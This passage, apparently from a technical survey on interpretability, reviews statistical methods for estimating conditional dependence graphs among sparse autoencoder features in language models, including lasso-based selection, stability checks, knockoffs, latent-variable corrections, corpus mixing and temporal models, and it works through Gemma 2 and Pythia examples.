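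They also prove that, with enough data, the criterion finds the true graph if that graph is among the candidates. The proof covers Gaussian data and graphs in which every cycle of four or more features has an edge joining two features that aren't consecutive in the cycle. It also requires $n$ to be much larger than $(p+2q)\log p$, where $q$ is a limit on the number of edges. For 131,072 features with ten neighbours each, that product is about 17 million. The true graph may also not be among the candidates. In the earlier example where irrepresentability failed, the lasso selected a false neighbour at every penalty that gave any edges, so no rule for choosing the penalty could have found the true graph.

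Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original paper on the nodewise lasso gives a penalty rule with a narrower aim, which is to limit the chance of drawing an edge between features that no path connects in the true graph. For 131,072 features, 200 samples and a 5 percent limit on that chance, the penalty is about 0.49. The rule does not limit false edges between features that a longer path connects, and in ordinary text that probably includes most pairs. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) runs the nodewise lasso with both this rule and the extended BIC.

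### StARS

StARS, Liu and colleagues' method, looks for a graph that stays roughly the same across subsamples. For a given penalty, it fits a graph to each of many subsamples. If a pair of features has an edge in a fraction $\theta$ of these graphs, two of the graphs differ on that edge with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. StARS averages this probability over all pairs, then lowers the penalty until the average reaches a limit, by default 0.05.

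The goal is a graph that contains all the true edges, even if it also contains some false ones. Liu and colleagues were thinking of gene networks, where later experiments can rule out a false edge but are unlikely to recover a missing one. On the simulated graph with 100 variables, StARS found 87 percent of the true edges, and 64 percent of the edges it selected were true. Their proof that StARS keeps every true edge assumes that the estimator finds them all in the subsamples once the penalty is low enough.

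The default limit on average disagreement, 0.05, is too loose for a large dictionary. With 8.6 billion pairs, it would allow about 220 million edges in each subsample, even if all of them were noise. The recommended subsample size, $10\sqrt{n}$, is also too small for rare features. With ten million tokens, each subsample would contain about 32,000, in which two linked features like those in the previous section would fire together only 0.23 times on average.

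### Stability selection

Stability selection also refits the model to many subsamples, each with half the data, but uses them to judge individual edges. It keeps an edge if it appears in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the subsamples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove a limit on the expected number of false edges, $V$:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{P},$$

where $q$ is the average number of edges selected per subsample and $P$ is the number of pairs. The limit applies only when $\pi$ is above one half. For example, if each subsample of a 131,072-feature dictionary gives 83,000 edges, keeping those that appear in 90 percent of subsamples gives at most one false edge on average.

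The proof assumes that the estimator does no worse than random guessing. More importantly, it assumes that the edges absent from the true graph are exchangeable, which in practice means that each is equally likely to appear by mistake. SAE features are unlikely to satisfy the second assumption, because their firing rates differ so much and some pairs without an edge are strongly correlated through other features.

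Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, remove both assumptions by splitting the data into pairs of non-overlapping halves. But their result limits a different quantity, the number of kept edges that the estimator would rarely select from a fresh sample of the same size. A false edge that the estimator selects almost every time doesn't count as an error. They also justify cut-offs below one half, but only by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of selection frequencies.

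Subsampling therefore can't remove a false edge caused by a failure of irrepresentability. Meinshausen and Bühlmann address this with the randomised lasso, which also varies the penalty on each feature at random. In the earlier example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the true neighbours of $Y$, and the lasso wrongly adds $X_3$, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Suppose each feature's penalty is either 0.1 or 0.2, with equal probability. With plenty of data, the lasso selects $X_3$ only when 0.6 times the sum of the penalties on $X_1$ and $X_2$ exceeds the penalty on $X_3$, which happens in five of the eight possible combinations. It selects $X_1$ and $X_2$ in all eight, so a 90 percent cut-off on selection frequency keeps both true neighbours and drops $X_3$.

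| Method | What it controls | Main weakness for a feature graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Prediction error | Keeps many false edges |
| Extended BIC | Fit, with a charge per edge | The candidates may not include the true graph |
| StARS | Average disagreement between subsamples | The default limit allows too many edges when $p$ is large |
| Stability selection | Expected number of false edges, if missing edges are exchangeable | Keeps false edges that recur |

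### Debiased estimates

Another approach is to test each edge separately. The lasso's penalty biases its coefficients, which makes them unsuitable for these tests, but a correction can remove most of the bias.

In the same example, a penalty of 0.1 gave $X_3$ a coefficient of 0.071 when the true value was zero. To correct it, predict $X_3$ from the other features and call the part left over $Z$. Then, with $r$ as the residual from the lasso for $Y$, compute

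$$\hat\beta_3^{\,debiased} = \hat\beta_3 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, r)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z, X_3)}.$$

$Z$ is the noise in $X_3$ and has variance 0.28. Its covariance with the residual is $-0.071 \times 0.28 = -0.02$, so the correction is $-0.02/0.28 = -0.071$ and the debiased coefficient is zero. Correcting the coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way returns them to 1.

On real data, $Z$ has to come from a second lasso, so some bias remains. It is negligible if the number of neighbours times $\log p$ is small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. With ten neighbours among 131,072 features, $n$ would have to be well above 14,000. When the bias is negligible, the debiased coefficient is approximately normal, and it and its standard error give a p-value for the edge. The standard errors also reflect the uncertainty caused by near-duplicate features. If two features have a correlation of 0.99, predicting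 one from the other leaves little residual variation, so their standard errors are about seven times as large as they would otherwise be.

With billions of pairs, some tiny p-values will occur by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accounts for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those kept. A p-value cut-off of 0.0000076 would let through about 65,500 false edges from 8.6 billion pairs. If 655,000 edges pass that cut-off, the estimated false discovery rate is 10 percent.

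P-values can also help estimate how many edges exist, so that the penalty doesn't determine the number. P-values for missing edges are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the number of large p-values shows roughly how many edges are missing. *Estimation of the complexity of a network under a Gaussian graphical model* (2026) uses lasso-based p-values to estimate the share of possible edges that are missing. In simulations with 200 observations and up to 1,000 features, this estimate correctly rose towards 1 as the true graphs became sparser.

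A large p-value for one pair is not evidence that its edge is missing, since there may be too little data. To measure evidence for a missing edge, Datta (2025), in *Bayes Factor Functions for Testing Partial Correlation Coefficients*, uses Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without a partial correlation. Under common priors, making this evidence ten times as strong takes about 100 times as much data. Datta instead assumes that if an edge exists, its effect has a prior that gives no weight to exactly zero. With the simplest such prior, the same increase in evidence takes about five times as much data. The test assumes Gaussian variables, so it too needs care with activations that are mostly zero.

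### Knockoffs

The knockoff method creates a fake version of each feature to compare with the original. The fake has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the researcher creates it without looking at the target, so it can't have a direct link to the target.

The researcher runs one lasso with both originals and fakes as predictors and subtracts the size of each fake's coefficient from the size of its original's. For a feature with no direct link to the target, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The final step is to choose the lowest cut-off $t$ for which

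$$\frac{1 + \text{number of differences at or below } -t}{\text{number of differences at or above } t}$$

is at most the target rate, such as 0.1.

In the example, the fake version of $X_3$ would also have a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$ and $X_2$. Because of shrinkage, the lasso would be as likely to select the fake as $X_3$ itself, so the false edge would have no advantage.

But knockoffs are hard to use on a whole dictionary. With a target rate of 0.1, a regression must select at least ten neighbours or none, so a graph method needs to pool comparisons across features. Making the fakes requires a good model of how all the features vary together, which for SAE activations is close to the problem of estimating the graph itself. For a near-duplicate feature, a valid fake is almost identical to the real one, so the comparison has little power.

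### A dependency graph for Gemma 2

The most direct attempt to estimate a dependency graph for SAE features is the work that *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* reports. It covers models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 27B, with detailed results for one layer of the latter. The SAE, from Gemma Scope, has about 131,000 features, and the text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The pipeline has five steps:

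1. Record activations on random passages, with 200 activation samples per feature.
2. For each feature, test its correlations with the others and keep a limited number of the strongest as candidate neighbours.
3. Try a range of penalties for each feature, then run a lasso on its candidates.
4. Combine the results with the AND rule.
5. Repeat this on 30 random samples. For each sample, also run the pipeline on a copy in which every feature's activations are in a separately shuffled order.

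Shuffling keeps each feature's activations but breaks every relation between features, so any edge found in the shuffled data is due to chance. The estimated false discovery rate is the number of these edges divided by the number found in the real data.

| Minimum number of resamples with the edge | Edges in real data | Edges expected from shuffled data | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
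| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The target was a rate of 10 percent, and the 57,047 edges that appear in at least two resamples meet it. For closer inspection, the post uses only the 302 edges that appear in all 30 resamples, which connect 227 features. The largest cluster has 98 features. Several small clusters have clear themes, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", negations, and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest clusters appear to be duplicated features. Groups within the largest cluster have less clear themes, and many contain a feature that doesn't fit.

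These 302 edges involve fewer features than the roughly 600 that random edges would have touched. But the themes may partly reflect which features fire often enough to be tested. If each sample consists of 200 random tokens, an average feature fires in only 18 percent of samples. Even a feature that fires on 1 percent of tokens has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in all 30. Requiring an edge to appear in every resample would then leave mostly very common features, which tend to track grammar.

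The post presents the work as a proof of concept. It describes the edges as a refinement of the correlations between features, because activations are not Gaussian and the screening step uses correlation. It also notes that each resample had only one shuffled copy, that several settings need more testing, and that stability across samples from one dataset doesn't show that the features are faithful to the model.

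The ICML version, *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, replaces correlation screening with "support-based screening", which presumably means screening features by the tokens on which they fire. This could help with rare features, which can look highly correlated because they share a single token. The paper also adds text from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. It reports that the graphs are sparse, stable and modular, and that decoder directions and plain correlations don't explain them well. The last finding is the most informative, because the penalty alone can make a graph sparse and modular.

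### What the shuffled data rule out

Shuffling is a good check for sampling noise. 1,981 pairs had an edge in at least two shuffled runs, whereas only about two pairs would have repeated if the same number of edges had been placed at random. Shuffling preserves each feature's firing rate, so it can account for chance edges that recur on the same pairs.

But shuffling tests whether features are related at all, not whether they are related given the others. In the earlier chain of judges, legal text and contracts, if the candidates lacked the legal-text feature, the lasso would join judges to contracts in almost every resample. Their correlation would be close to zero in the shuffled data, so the edge would easily pass the test. The false neighbour $X_3$ would also pass, because its shuffled copy would lose the correlations with $X_1$ and $X_2$ that caused the error, whereas a knockoff would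 keep them.

The 3.5 percent rate therefore estimates the share of the 57,047 edges that would appear even if no features were related. The share that do not reflect conditional dependence could be much higher.

The theory of stability selection doesn't fill this gap, because its basic error limit needs a selection frequency of 50 percent and two resamples out of 30 is only 7 percent. Between 1,389 and 5,286 edges would pass the 50 percent mark. An edge with a lower frequency may still be real, since a link between rare features can appear only in the few samples where both fire, but the error limit gives no assurance about it.

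The table implies that each resample produced between about 12,000 and 16,000 edges. With those numbers, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's formula gives fewer than 0.1 false edges on average among the 1,389 edges found in at least 20 resamples. However, the formula assumes exchangeability, and the repeated edges in the shuffled data are evidence against that. Shah and Samworth's limit doesn't need this assumption, but if we use it to count edges with a selection probability of 10 percent or less, it comes to several thousand, which is more than the 1,389 edges found.

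### True edges that screening removes

Screening saves a great deal of computation, because each lasso then has a short list of candidates instead of 131,000. The risk is that a feature can be a true neighbour without being correlated with the target. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let

$$Y = X_1 - 0.5\,X_2 + \text{noise}.$$

For example, $Y$ might respond to legal prose and be suppressed by the numbers that often come with it. The covariance between $Y$ and $X_2$ is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, because the direct negative effect exactly cancels the positive one through $X_1$. But if the noise has variance 0.25, so that $Y$ has variance 1, their partial correlation given $X_1$ is

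$$\frac{0 - 0.75 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.75^2)(1-0.5^2)}} \approx -0.65.$$

This is a strong edge. With a penalty of 0.1 and plenty of data, a lasso with both candidates finds it and gives $X_2$ a coefficient of −0.3. A correlation screen removes $X_2$ from the candidates for $Y$ and $Y$ from the candidates for $X_2$, so neither the OR rule nor more data can recover the edge.

*Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026) provides a partial safeguard in its software for protein networks. An optional screen removes the most weakly correlated pairs, by default the bottom fifth, but keeps any pair supported by earlier biological evidence. SAE features rarely have comparable outside evidence. Screening can also remove many edges. In a simulation in *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* (2026), the lasso targets 11 features when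 all are available, but only 5 after a screen for association with the exposure of interest.

### False edges that screening creates

Screening can also discard the features that separate two others. In the example with the false neighbour $X_3$, if the noise in $Y$ has variance 1, $Y$ has a correlation of 0.58 with each of its true neighbours, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but 0.69 with $X_3$. A screen that keeps only the strongest candidate for each feature will keep $X_3$ for $Y$, and $Y$ for $X_3$. The lasso for each will then select the other, so the false edge passes even the strict AND rule, and both of $Y$'s true edges are lost.

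In practice, a screen keeps more than one candidate per feature, but a large dictionary may contain many fragments and near-duplicates of one concept. If these have the strongest correlations with a feature, they could fill its candidate list and exclude a true neighbour whose correlation is weaker.

A check after fitting the lasso to the candidates catches both kinds of error with little extra computation. It computes the covariance between the lasso's residual and each feature that the screen removed. If the absolute value is above the penalty, the full lasso would not have left that feature out, so the feature is added to the candidates and the lasso is run again, until no such features remain. In the suppression example, a lasso with only $X_1$ leaves a residual whose covariance with $X_2$ is −0.325, well beyond the penalty of 0.1 in absolute value, so $X_2$ returns. In the other example,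 with $Y$ on its original scale, a lasso with only $X_3$ leaves a covariance of 0.34 with each of the true neighbours, so both return. The final answer is the same as it would be without screening, so it still includes the lasso's own false edge to $X_3$, which is left for a debiased estimate or a knockoff to remove.

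## Hidden causes, mixed corpora and pooled tokens

A debiased estimate or a knockoff can remove a false edge that the lasso creates, because the data contain the features that explain the dependence. Neither can remove an edge caused by a variable missing from the data. Candés and Soltanolkotabi (2012), in *Discussion*, give an example from finance. The stock prices of several companies can look dependent only because all the companies rely on a commodity whose price is not in the data. The dependence is real given the recorded prices alone, so a correct test will keep the edges, even though they are not direct links between the companies.

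### What can act as a hidden cause

For SAE features, the commodity could be almost anything that affects which features fire.

| Hidden cause | Example of two features it links | Can a researcher record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Judges and contracts, which both appear in legal text | Roughly, with topic labels |
| Genre | Brackets and variable names, which both appear in source code | Often, from where the text came from |
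| Token identity | A month and a protest, if both features respond to the word "March" | Yes |
| Position | Two features that respond to the start of a passage | Yes |
| A concept missing from the dictionary | Two features that each pick up part of the concept | No |
| Reconstruction error | Two features whose encoder directions overlap with the same error | Yes, but it has as many dimensions as the activation vector |

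The last row applies only to SAEs. The encoder computes a feature's raw score from the whole activation vector, which is the reconstruction plus an error. If the error often points in the same direction, it raises or lowers the scores of every feature whose encoder overlaps with that direction. By definition, the error is what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so conditioning on the other features may not remove its effect.

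A topic or a genre matters less if other features in the dictionary reveal it. How much less depends on how many there are.

### One topic behind many features

Suppose that $m$ features each have a correlation of 0.7 with the topic of the text and no other connection. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the topic is not among the variables, the partial correlation of two features given the other $m-2$ is

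$$\frac{0.49}{1+0.49\,(m-2)}.$$

| Features on the topic | Pairs | Partial correlation of each pair | Variance of the topic that the other features leave unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.01 | 1% |

With 100 features, the 98 outside a given pair together determine the topic almost exactly, so controlling for them is nearly the same as controlling for the topic. With three features, only one is left, and it is a poor proxy for the topic.

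The false edges get weaker as the number of features $m$ grows, but there are many more of them. With unlimited data, the lasso gives all the predictors the same coefficient by symmetry, $(0.49-\lambda)/(1+0.49(m-2))$, so a penalty $\lambda$ below 0.49 removes none of the false edges. With 100 features and a penalty of 0.1, each false edge has a coefficient of 0.008, which any sensible cut-off would delete. With three features and the same penalty, the coefficient is 0.26, and a cut-off high enough to delete it would also delete many real edges.

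False edges from a hidden topic persist when few other features indicate that topic. This is most likely for narrow subjects, since a dictionary may have only two or three features for them. A dedicated topic feature helps, but it has to be very accurate. Even if its correlation with the topic is 0.95, two topic-related features still have a partial correlation of 0.09 given that feature.

Screening can bring the problem back even when the dictionary has enough features to avoid it. Suppose all 100 features are available, but screening leaves each lasso with only two candidates. The partial correlation between a feature and either candidate, given the other candidate, is then 0.33 instead of 0.01. As before, neither resampling nor shuffling would expose the false edge.

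Methods that look for groups of nodes could also make false edges more likely. The method by Ambroise and colleagues estimates which nodes belong to the same group and lowers the penalty on edges between them. Features that share a hidden topic would probably look like a group, so the false edges between them would get the lower penalty.

### Sparse minus low-rank

A hidden cause leaves a recognizable pattern in the precision matrix, and Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, use this pattern to separate its effects from direct links. Suppose the observed variables $x_O$ and the hidden ones $x_H$ are jointly Gaussian. Their joint precision matrix has four blocks,

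$$K=\begin{pmatrix}K_O & K_{OH}\\ K_{HO} & K_H\end{pmatrix},$$

and the log density is, up to a constant, $-\tfrac12$ times

$$x_O^\top K_O\,x_O+2\,x_O^\top K_{OH}\,x_H+x_H^\top K_H\,x_H.$$

Nobody observes $x_H$, so we average over it. For Gaussian variables, this amounts to replacing $x_H$ with its mean given $x_O$, which is $-K_H^{-1}K_{HO}\,x_O$. The last two terms then combine into $-x_O^\top K_{OH}K_H^{-1}K_{HO}\,x_O$, and the precision matrix of the observed variables is

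$$\Sigma_O^{-1}=\underbrace{K_O}_{S}-\underbrace{K_{OH}\,K_H^{-1}\,K_{HO}}_{L}.$$

The matrix $S$ has a zero for every pair of features with no direct link, so it is the part a researcher wants. The matrix $L$ holds the hidden variables' contribution. It usually has few zeros, but its rank is at most the number of hidden variables. In the one-topic example with 100 features, $S$ is diagonal because there are no direct links, while $L$ has rank 1 and every entry equals 0.019.

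The estimator looks for both matrices at once:

$$(\hat S,\hat L)=\arg\min_{S,L}\Big\{\mathrm{tr}\big((S-L)\,\Sigma_n\big)-\log\det(S-L)+\lambda\big(\gamma\lVert S\rVert_1+\mathrm{tr}(L)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\Sigma_n$ is the sample covariance matrix, $S-L$ must be positive definite, and $L$ must have no negative eigenvalues. The first two terms measure fit, as in the graphical lasso. The penalty on $\lVert S\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $S$, sets many of those entries to zero. The trace of $L$ is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalizing it sets many eigenvalues to zero and keeps the rank low. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two penalties. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

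The nonzero off-diagonal entries of $\hat S$ are the edges, and the rank of $\hat L$ is the estimated number of hidden variables. The method does not identify those variables, because infinitely many arrangements of hidden variables give the same $L$.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues modeled the monthly stock returns of 84 large companies from 1990 to 2007. An ordinary sparse estimate had 646 edges. Adding five hidden variables reduced this to 135 edges, and the model fit the sample distribution more closely despite having fewer parameters in total. The strongest remaining edges included AT&T with Verizon and Merrill Lynch with Morgan Stanley.

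### When the two parts can be told apart

A matrix can be both sparse and low-rank. If a hidden cause acts on only two features, $L$ has a single nonzero entry off the diagonal (and its mirror image), just as $S$ would if the two had a direct link. No method can distinguish these cases using only the covariance matrix. Conversely, a densely connected group of features can look like the effect of a hidden cause.

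Two conditions rule this out. Each feature must have few direct links, and the effect of the hidden variables must be spread over many features. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measure the spread with a quantity $\xi$, which equals 1 when a hidden effect is concentrated on a single feature and falls to about $\sqrt{h/p}$ when the effects of $h$ hidden variables are spread evenly over $p$ features. In the simplest version of the condition, $\xi$ times the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of $S$ must be below one half. The proof that the estimator works also assumes a form of irrepresentability, so correcting for hidden causes does not remove that requirement.

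These conditions are demanding for a topic. If one hidden cause acts equally on $m$ features and no others, $\xi$ is about $2/\sqrt m$. With ten nonzero entries per row of $S$, the simple condition holds only when $m$ is above 1,600. But with that many features and no direct links among them, the partial correlation between any two is below 0.001, however strongly the topic affects them. The guarantee therefore covers broad causes, whose individual false edges are weak, and not the narrow ones that produce strong edges. (The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the estimator may well work for smaller $m$.)

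### The debate over the estimator

The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper with six comments, each titled *Discussion*, and a reply. Only two of the comments tested whether modelling hidden variables helps, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Yuan (2012) simulated 198 observed variables and two hidden ones, each linked to all 198. Ignoring the hidden variables gave clearly worse graphs. A variant that fixed a maximum rank for $L$, instead of penalizing its trace, did slightly better than the original estimator. Giraud and Tsybakov (2012) generated a sparse graph of 30 variables, hid three randomly chosen connected variables, and drew 30 samples. Their version of the method, built on the nodewise lasso, did no better with a low-rank part than without one.

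In *Rejoinder*, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012) suggest that the hidden variables in the second simulation may have had few neighbours. They expect the method to be most useful when each hidden variable affects many observed ones, which agrees with the calculation above. But a researcher rarely knows which situation applies, and Giraud and Tsybakov point out that nobody can check the conditions on a given dataset.

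Another complaint was the amount of data required. With hidden variables, the proof needs a number of samples at least proportional to the number of features. Candès and Soltanolkotabi very roughly estimate the requirement at $d^4p$, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours, compared with $d^2\log p$ when there are no hidden variables. For 16,384 features with ten neighbours each, that is about 160 million samples instead of about 1,000, before constants. They ask whether someone who uses the method as a precaution needs the larger number even if there is no hidden cause. The rejoinder leaves the question open, but acknowledges that far fewer samples might be enough if only the direct links matter and $L$ is a nuisance parameter.

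Ren and Zhou (2012) show that ignoring the hidden variables is sometimes safe. If every entry of $L$ is small compared with sampling noise, which is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, a purely sparse estimate followed by a cut-off recovers the direct links. In the one-topic example with 100 features, the entries of 0.019 are just below this level with 10,000 samples but about nine times that level with a million. More data therefore makes the condition harder to meet when the set of features is fixed, which is why the rejoinder calls it "quite stringent".

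Lauritzen and Meinshausen (2012) agree that a sparse graph is often more plausible once the effects of a few hidden variables are removed. But when they reanalysed the stock returns with a limit on the rank, the individual edges were uncertain. Their graph had 136 edges, 77 of which also appeared in the original. When they refitted it to 2,000 bootstrap samples, which redraw the data with replacement, only 28 edges appeared in more than half of the refitted graphs.

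Two further obstacles apply to SAE features. The first is that the method does not suit working one feature at a time. According to the rejoinder, a limit on the number of neighbours constrains each column of the matrix separately, whereas low rank constrains all the columns together. A low-rank version of the nodewise lasso would therefore have to solve all its regressions jointly, and they could no longer run on separate machines. The second obstacle is scale. In 2012, the newest solvers for the original estimator handled several thousand variables.

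The theory is also limited to Gaussian variables. Wainwright (2012) raises the extension to on/off variables as an open question, because a missing edge in an Ising model need not produce a zero in the inverse covariance matrix, even without hidden causes. For most feature graphs, it is simpler to record the suspected cause and include it among the variables.

### Mixed corpora

The source of a text is one hidden cause that is usually easy to record. Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of tokens from two corpora. Two features each fire on 10 percent of tokens in the first corpus and 0.1 percent in the second. Within each corpus, they fire independently.

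In the pooled data, each feature fires on 5.05 percent of tokens. If the features were independent, they would fire together on 0.255 percent of tokens. They fire together on about 0.5 percent, the average of 1 percent in one corpus and 0.0001 percent in the other, which is 1.96 times the rate expected under independence. An Ising model with states 0 and 1 would give the two features a coupling of 0.78, even though they are independent within each corpus.

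The excess is much larger when features fire in only a small part of the data. If two features fire only in the same share $\pi$ of the text and are independent within it, they fire together $1/\pi$ times as often as they would if they were independent across the whole corpus. If legal text made up 4 percent of the corpus, two unrelated features that fire only in legal text would produce the 25-fold excess in the earlier example of marginal dependence.

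The most direct remedy is to stratify by estimating a separate graph for each corpus. Ambroise and colleagues did this with the activity of 26 genes in 133 breast cancer patients, fitting one graph to the patients whose tumours disappeared completely after chemotherapy and another to the rest. The two graphs had very different structures, although with so few patients some of the difference may be noise.

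When features fire rarely, separate graphs for each corpus are hard to compare. In the example above, two unlinked features fire together once per hundred tokens in the first corpus and once per million in the second. A million tokens from each corpus would give ample evidence about the pair in the first and almost none in the second. An edge that appears only in the first graph may therefore reflect a dependency that exists in both corpora.

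Stratifying can also create dependence if the features influenced which texts went into the corpus. Suppose chemistry and medicine each appear in 10 percent of web pages, independently, and someone builds a corpus from pages that mention at least one of them. Each topic then appears in 53 percent of the selected pages. If the topics were still independent, 28 percent of these pages would mention both, but only 5 percent do. Features for the two topics would therefore get a strong negative edge.

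A second option is to pool the data and condition on the corpus by adding a corpus label to every regression. In a logistic regression, the label lets each feature have its own base rate in each corpus. In the example, this reduces the coupling from 0.78 to zero. The label's coefficient should have no penalty, because shrinking it would leave part of the corpus effect in the estimated couplings between features. For a linear model, subtracting each feature's mean within each corpus has the same effect. Conditioning uses all the data in one fit, but assumes the links between features are the same in every corpus and only the base rates differ.

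Joint estimation relaxes that assumption by estimating what the groups share along with what is specific to each. Shutta, Scholtens and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-study factor-based Gaussian graphical models*, split the covariance matrix of group $s$ into

$$\Sigma_s=\big(\Phi\Phi^\top+\Gamma\big)+\big(\Lambda_s\Lambda_s^\top+H_s\big).$$

$\Phi$ describes how the variables depend on hidden factors that all groups share, and $\Lambda_s$ does the same for factors specific to group $s$. $\Gamma$ and $H_s$ are diagonal noise terms. Inverting the first bracket gives a shared graph, and inverting the second gives a graph for group $s$. Shutta and colleagues applied this method to changes in 60 blood metabolites after a glucose drink, in 2,887 pregnant women without gestational diabetes and 576 with it. Some links between amino acids and acylcarnitines, compounds involved in burning fat, differed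 between the groups.

Because both noise terms in this method are diagonal, every edge in its graphs comes from a hidden factor. Chandrasekaran and colleagues try to remove such edges, while Shutta and colleagues sort them into shared and specific ones. Applied to SAE features, the method could show that a group of legal features moves together in only one corpus, but not which of those features are directly linked.

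None of these remedies deals with variety inside a corpus. FineWeb, the source of text for the Gemma 2 graph, contains many kinds of web page, and a single label for the whole collection would not distinguish between them.

### Neighbouring tokens

The recovery theorems assume independent samples, but a feature for legal text that fires on one token will probably fire on many of the next ones. This makes the sample smaller than it looks. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of $\rho^k$ between their activations on tokens $k$ apart. By a standard result for time series, the variance of their sample correlation is larger than with independent tokens by a factor of

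$$\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.9, the factor is 9.5, so ten million consecutive tokens give about as much information about this pair as a million independent ones. In the earlier calculation for a dictionary of 131,072 features, ten million tokens were enough to separate linked pairs from unlinked ones and a million were too few. Features that stay active for a sentence or a paragraph could therefore need closer to 100 million consecutive tokens.

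Checks based on resampling also need adjusting. If two random subsamples contain different tokens from the same passage, a chance overlap between two features there can appear in both subsamples, making the edge look more stable than it is. Shuffling single tokens breaks up each feature's runs of firing, so the shuffled data contain fewer chance correlations than real, unrelated features would have, and the estimated false discovery rate is too low. The simplest safeguard is to take one token from each passage. If that discards too much data, a researcher can resample whole documents, and shuffle whole passages of equal length separately for each feature, which keeps the runs intact.

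### Averaging over a sentence

Some methods, such as CircuitLasso, avoid the problem by averaging each feature's activation over the tokens in a sentence or prompt, so that each sentence or prompt is one sample. The averages also contain fewer zeros, which suits linear models better, but averaging changes which features get an edge.

Suppose 10 percent of sentences are about court rulings, and every sentence has 20 tokens. In each court sentence, a feature for courts fires on one token and a feature for ruling verbs fires on a different token, both with strength 1. Neither feature fires anywhere else.

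| | Single tokens | Sentence averages |
|---|---|---|
| Court feature | Fires on 0.5% of tokens | 0.05 in court sentences, 0 in others |
| Ruling feature | Fires on 0.5% of tokens | 0.05 in court sentences, 0 in others |
| Correlation | −0.005 | 1 |

The two features never fire on the same token, yet their averages are identical. The edge between the averages correctly reflects that the features occur in the same sentences, but it does not show that the model represents both concepts at the same point in the text.

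Averaging also turns sentence length into a hidden cause. If two features each fire once in every sentence, with strength 1, both averages equal one divided by the number of tokens. The averages are then perfectly correlated across sentences of different lengths, even though neither feature gives information about the other. Adding sentence length to the regressions reduces this problem. Recording only whether each feature fires somewhere in the sentence removes the correlation in this example, but length can still correlate features in other cases because longer sentences give every feature more chances to fire.

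### Separating earlier tokens from the current one

Analysing single tokens can also leave causes hidden, because those causes may be on earlier tokens. Suppose feature C on one token makes both A and B more likely on the next, and A and B have no other connection. If A and B each have a correlation of 0.7 with C's earlier activation, they have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. C's current activation may not account for this correlation, but including the previous token's activations among the predictors would.

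Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, build this idea into the training of the dictionary. Their model of the activation vector $x_t$ at token $t$ is

$$x_t=A\,z_t,\qquad z_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{L}B_\tau\,z_{t-\tau}+M\,z_t+\epsilon_t.$$

The vector $z_t$ contains the features, and the columns of $A$ are their directions. $B_\tau$ describes how features depend on features $\tau$ tokens earlier, $M$ describes how features depend on others at the same token, and $\epsilon_t$ is noise. The dependencies in $M$ must not form a cycle. Training fits the features together with $B_\tau$ and $M$ by minimizing the reconstruction error, the size of the noise and a lasso penalty on the entries of $B_\tau$ and $M$.

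Different versions of such a model can fit the same data, so Song and colleagues also work out when the answer is unique. (They replaced the theory of an earlier version, because one of its assumptions can't hold in a linear model.) The main assumptions are:

- The noise is independent across tokens and across features, and at most one feature has Gaussian noise.
- The directions in $A$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more features than dimensions.
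- The matrix for the longest lag has full rank, and the influence of past tokens dies out over time.

Even then, the features are determined only up to an arbitrary invertible mixing. Recovering each one separately, up to order and scale, also requires sparse estimation and a structure in $M$ where each feature either affects no other feature at the same token or affects at least one that nothing else affects. A weaker version of this condition lets the features form separate groups, but then the model recovers only the groups.

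On artificial data that follow the model, the method recovered both kinds of dependence. With 128 to 1,024 features, the average correlation between true and recovered features was about 0.9. An earlier method ran out of memory above 200 features.

Song and colleagues then trained it on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, with lags of up to 20 tokens. The links across tokens are easy to interpret. For example, a feature for nationalities such as "Japanese" leads to a feature for the nouns that follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81. In legal text, a feature for "appeals" leads to one for "affirmed". The same-token links they report are weaker, with coefficients of 0.23 between two features for court citations and 0.02 between features for a month and a full date.

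To compare the method with an ordinary SAE, they chose three kinds of text with obvious patterns. For each kind, they took the strongest link between features specific to that text and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients.

| Text | SAE followed by regression | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

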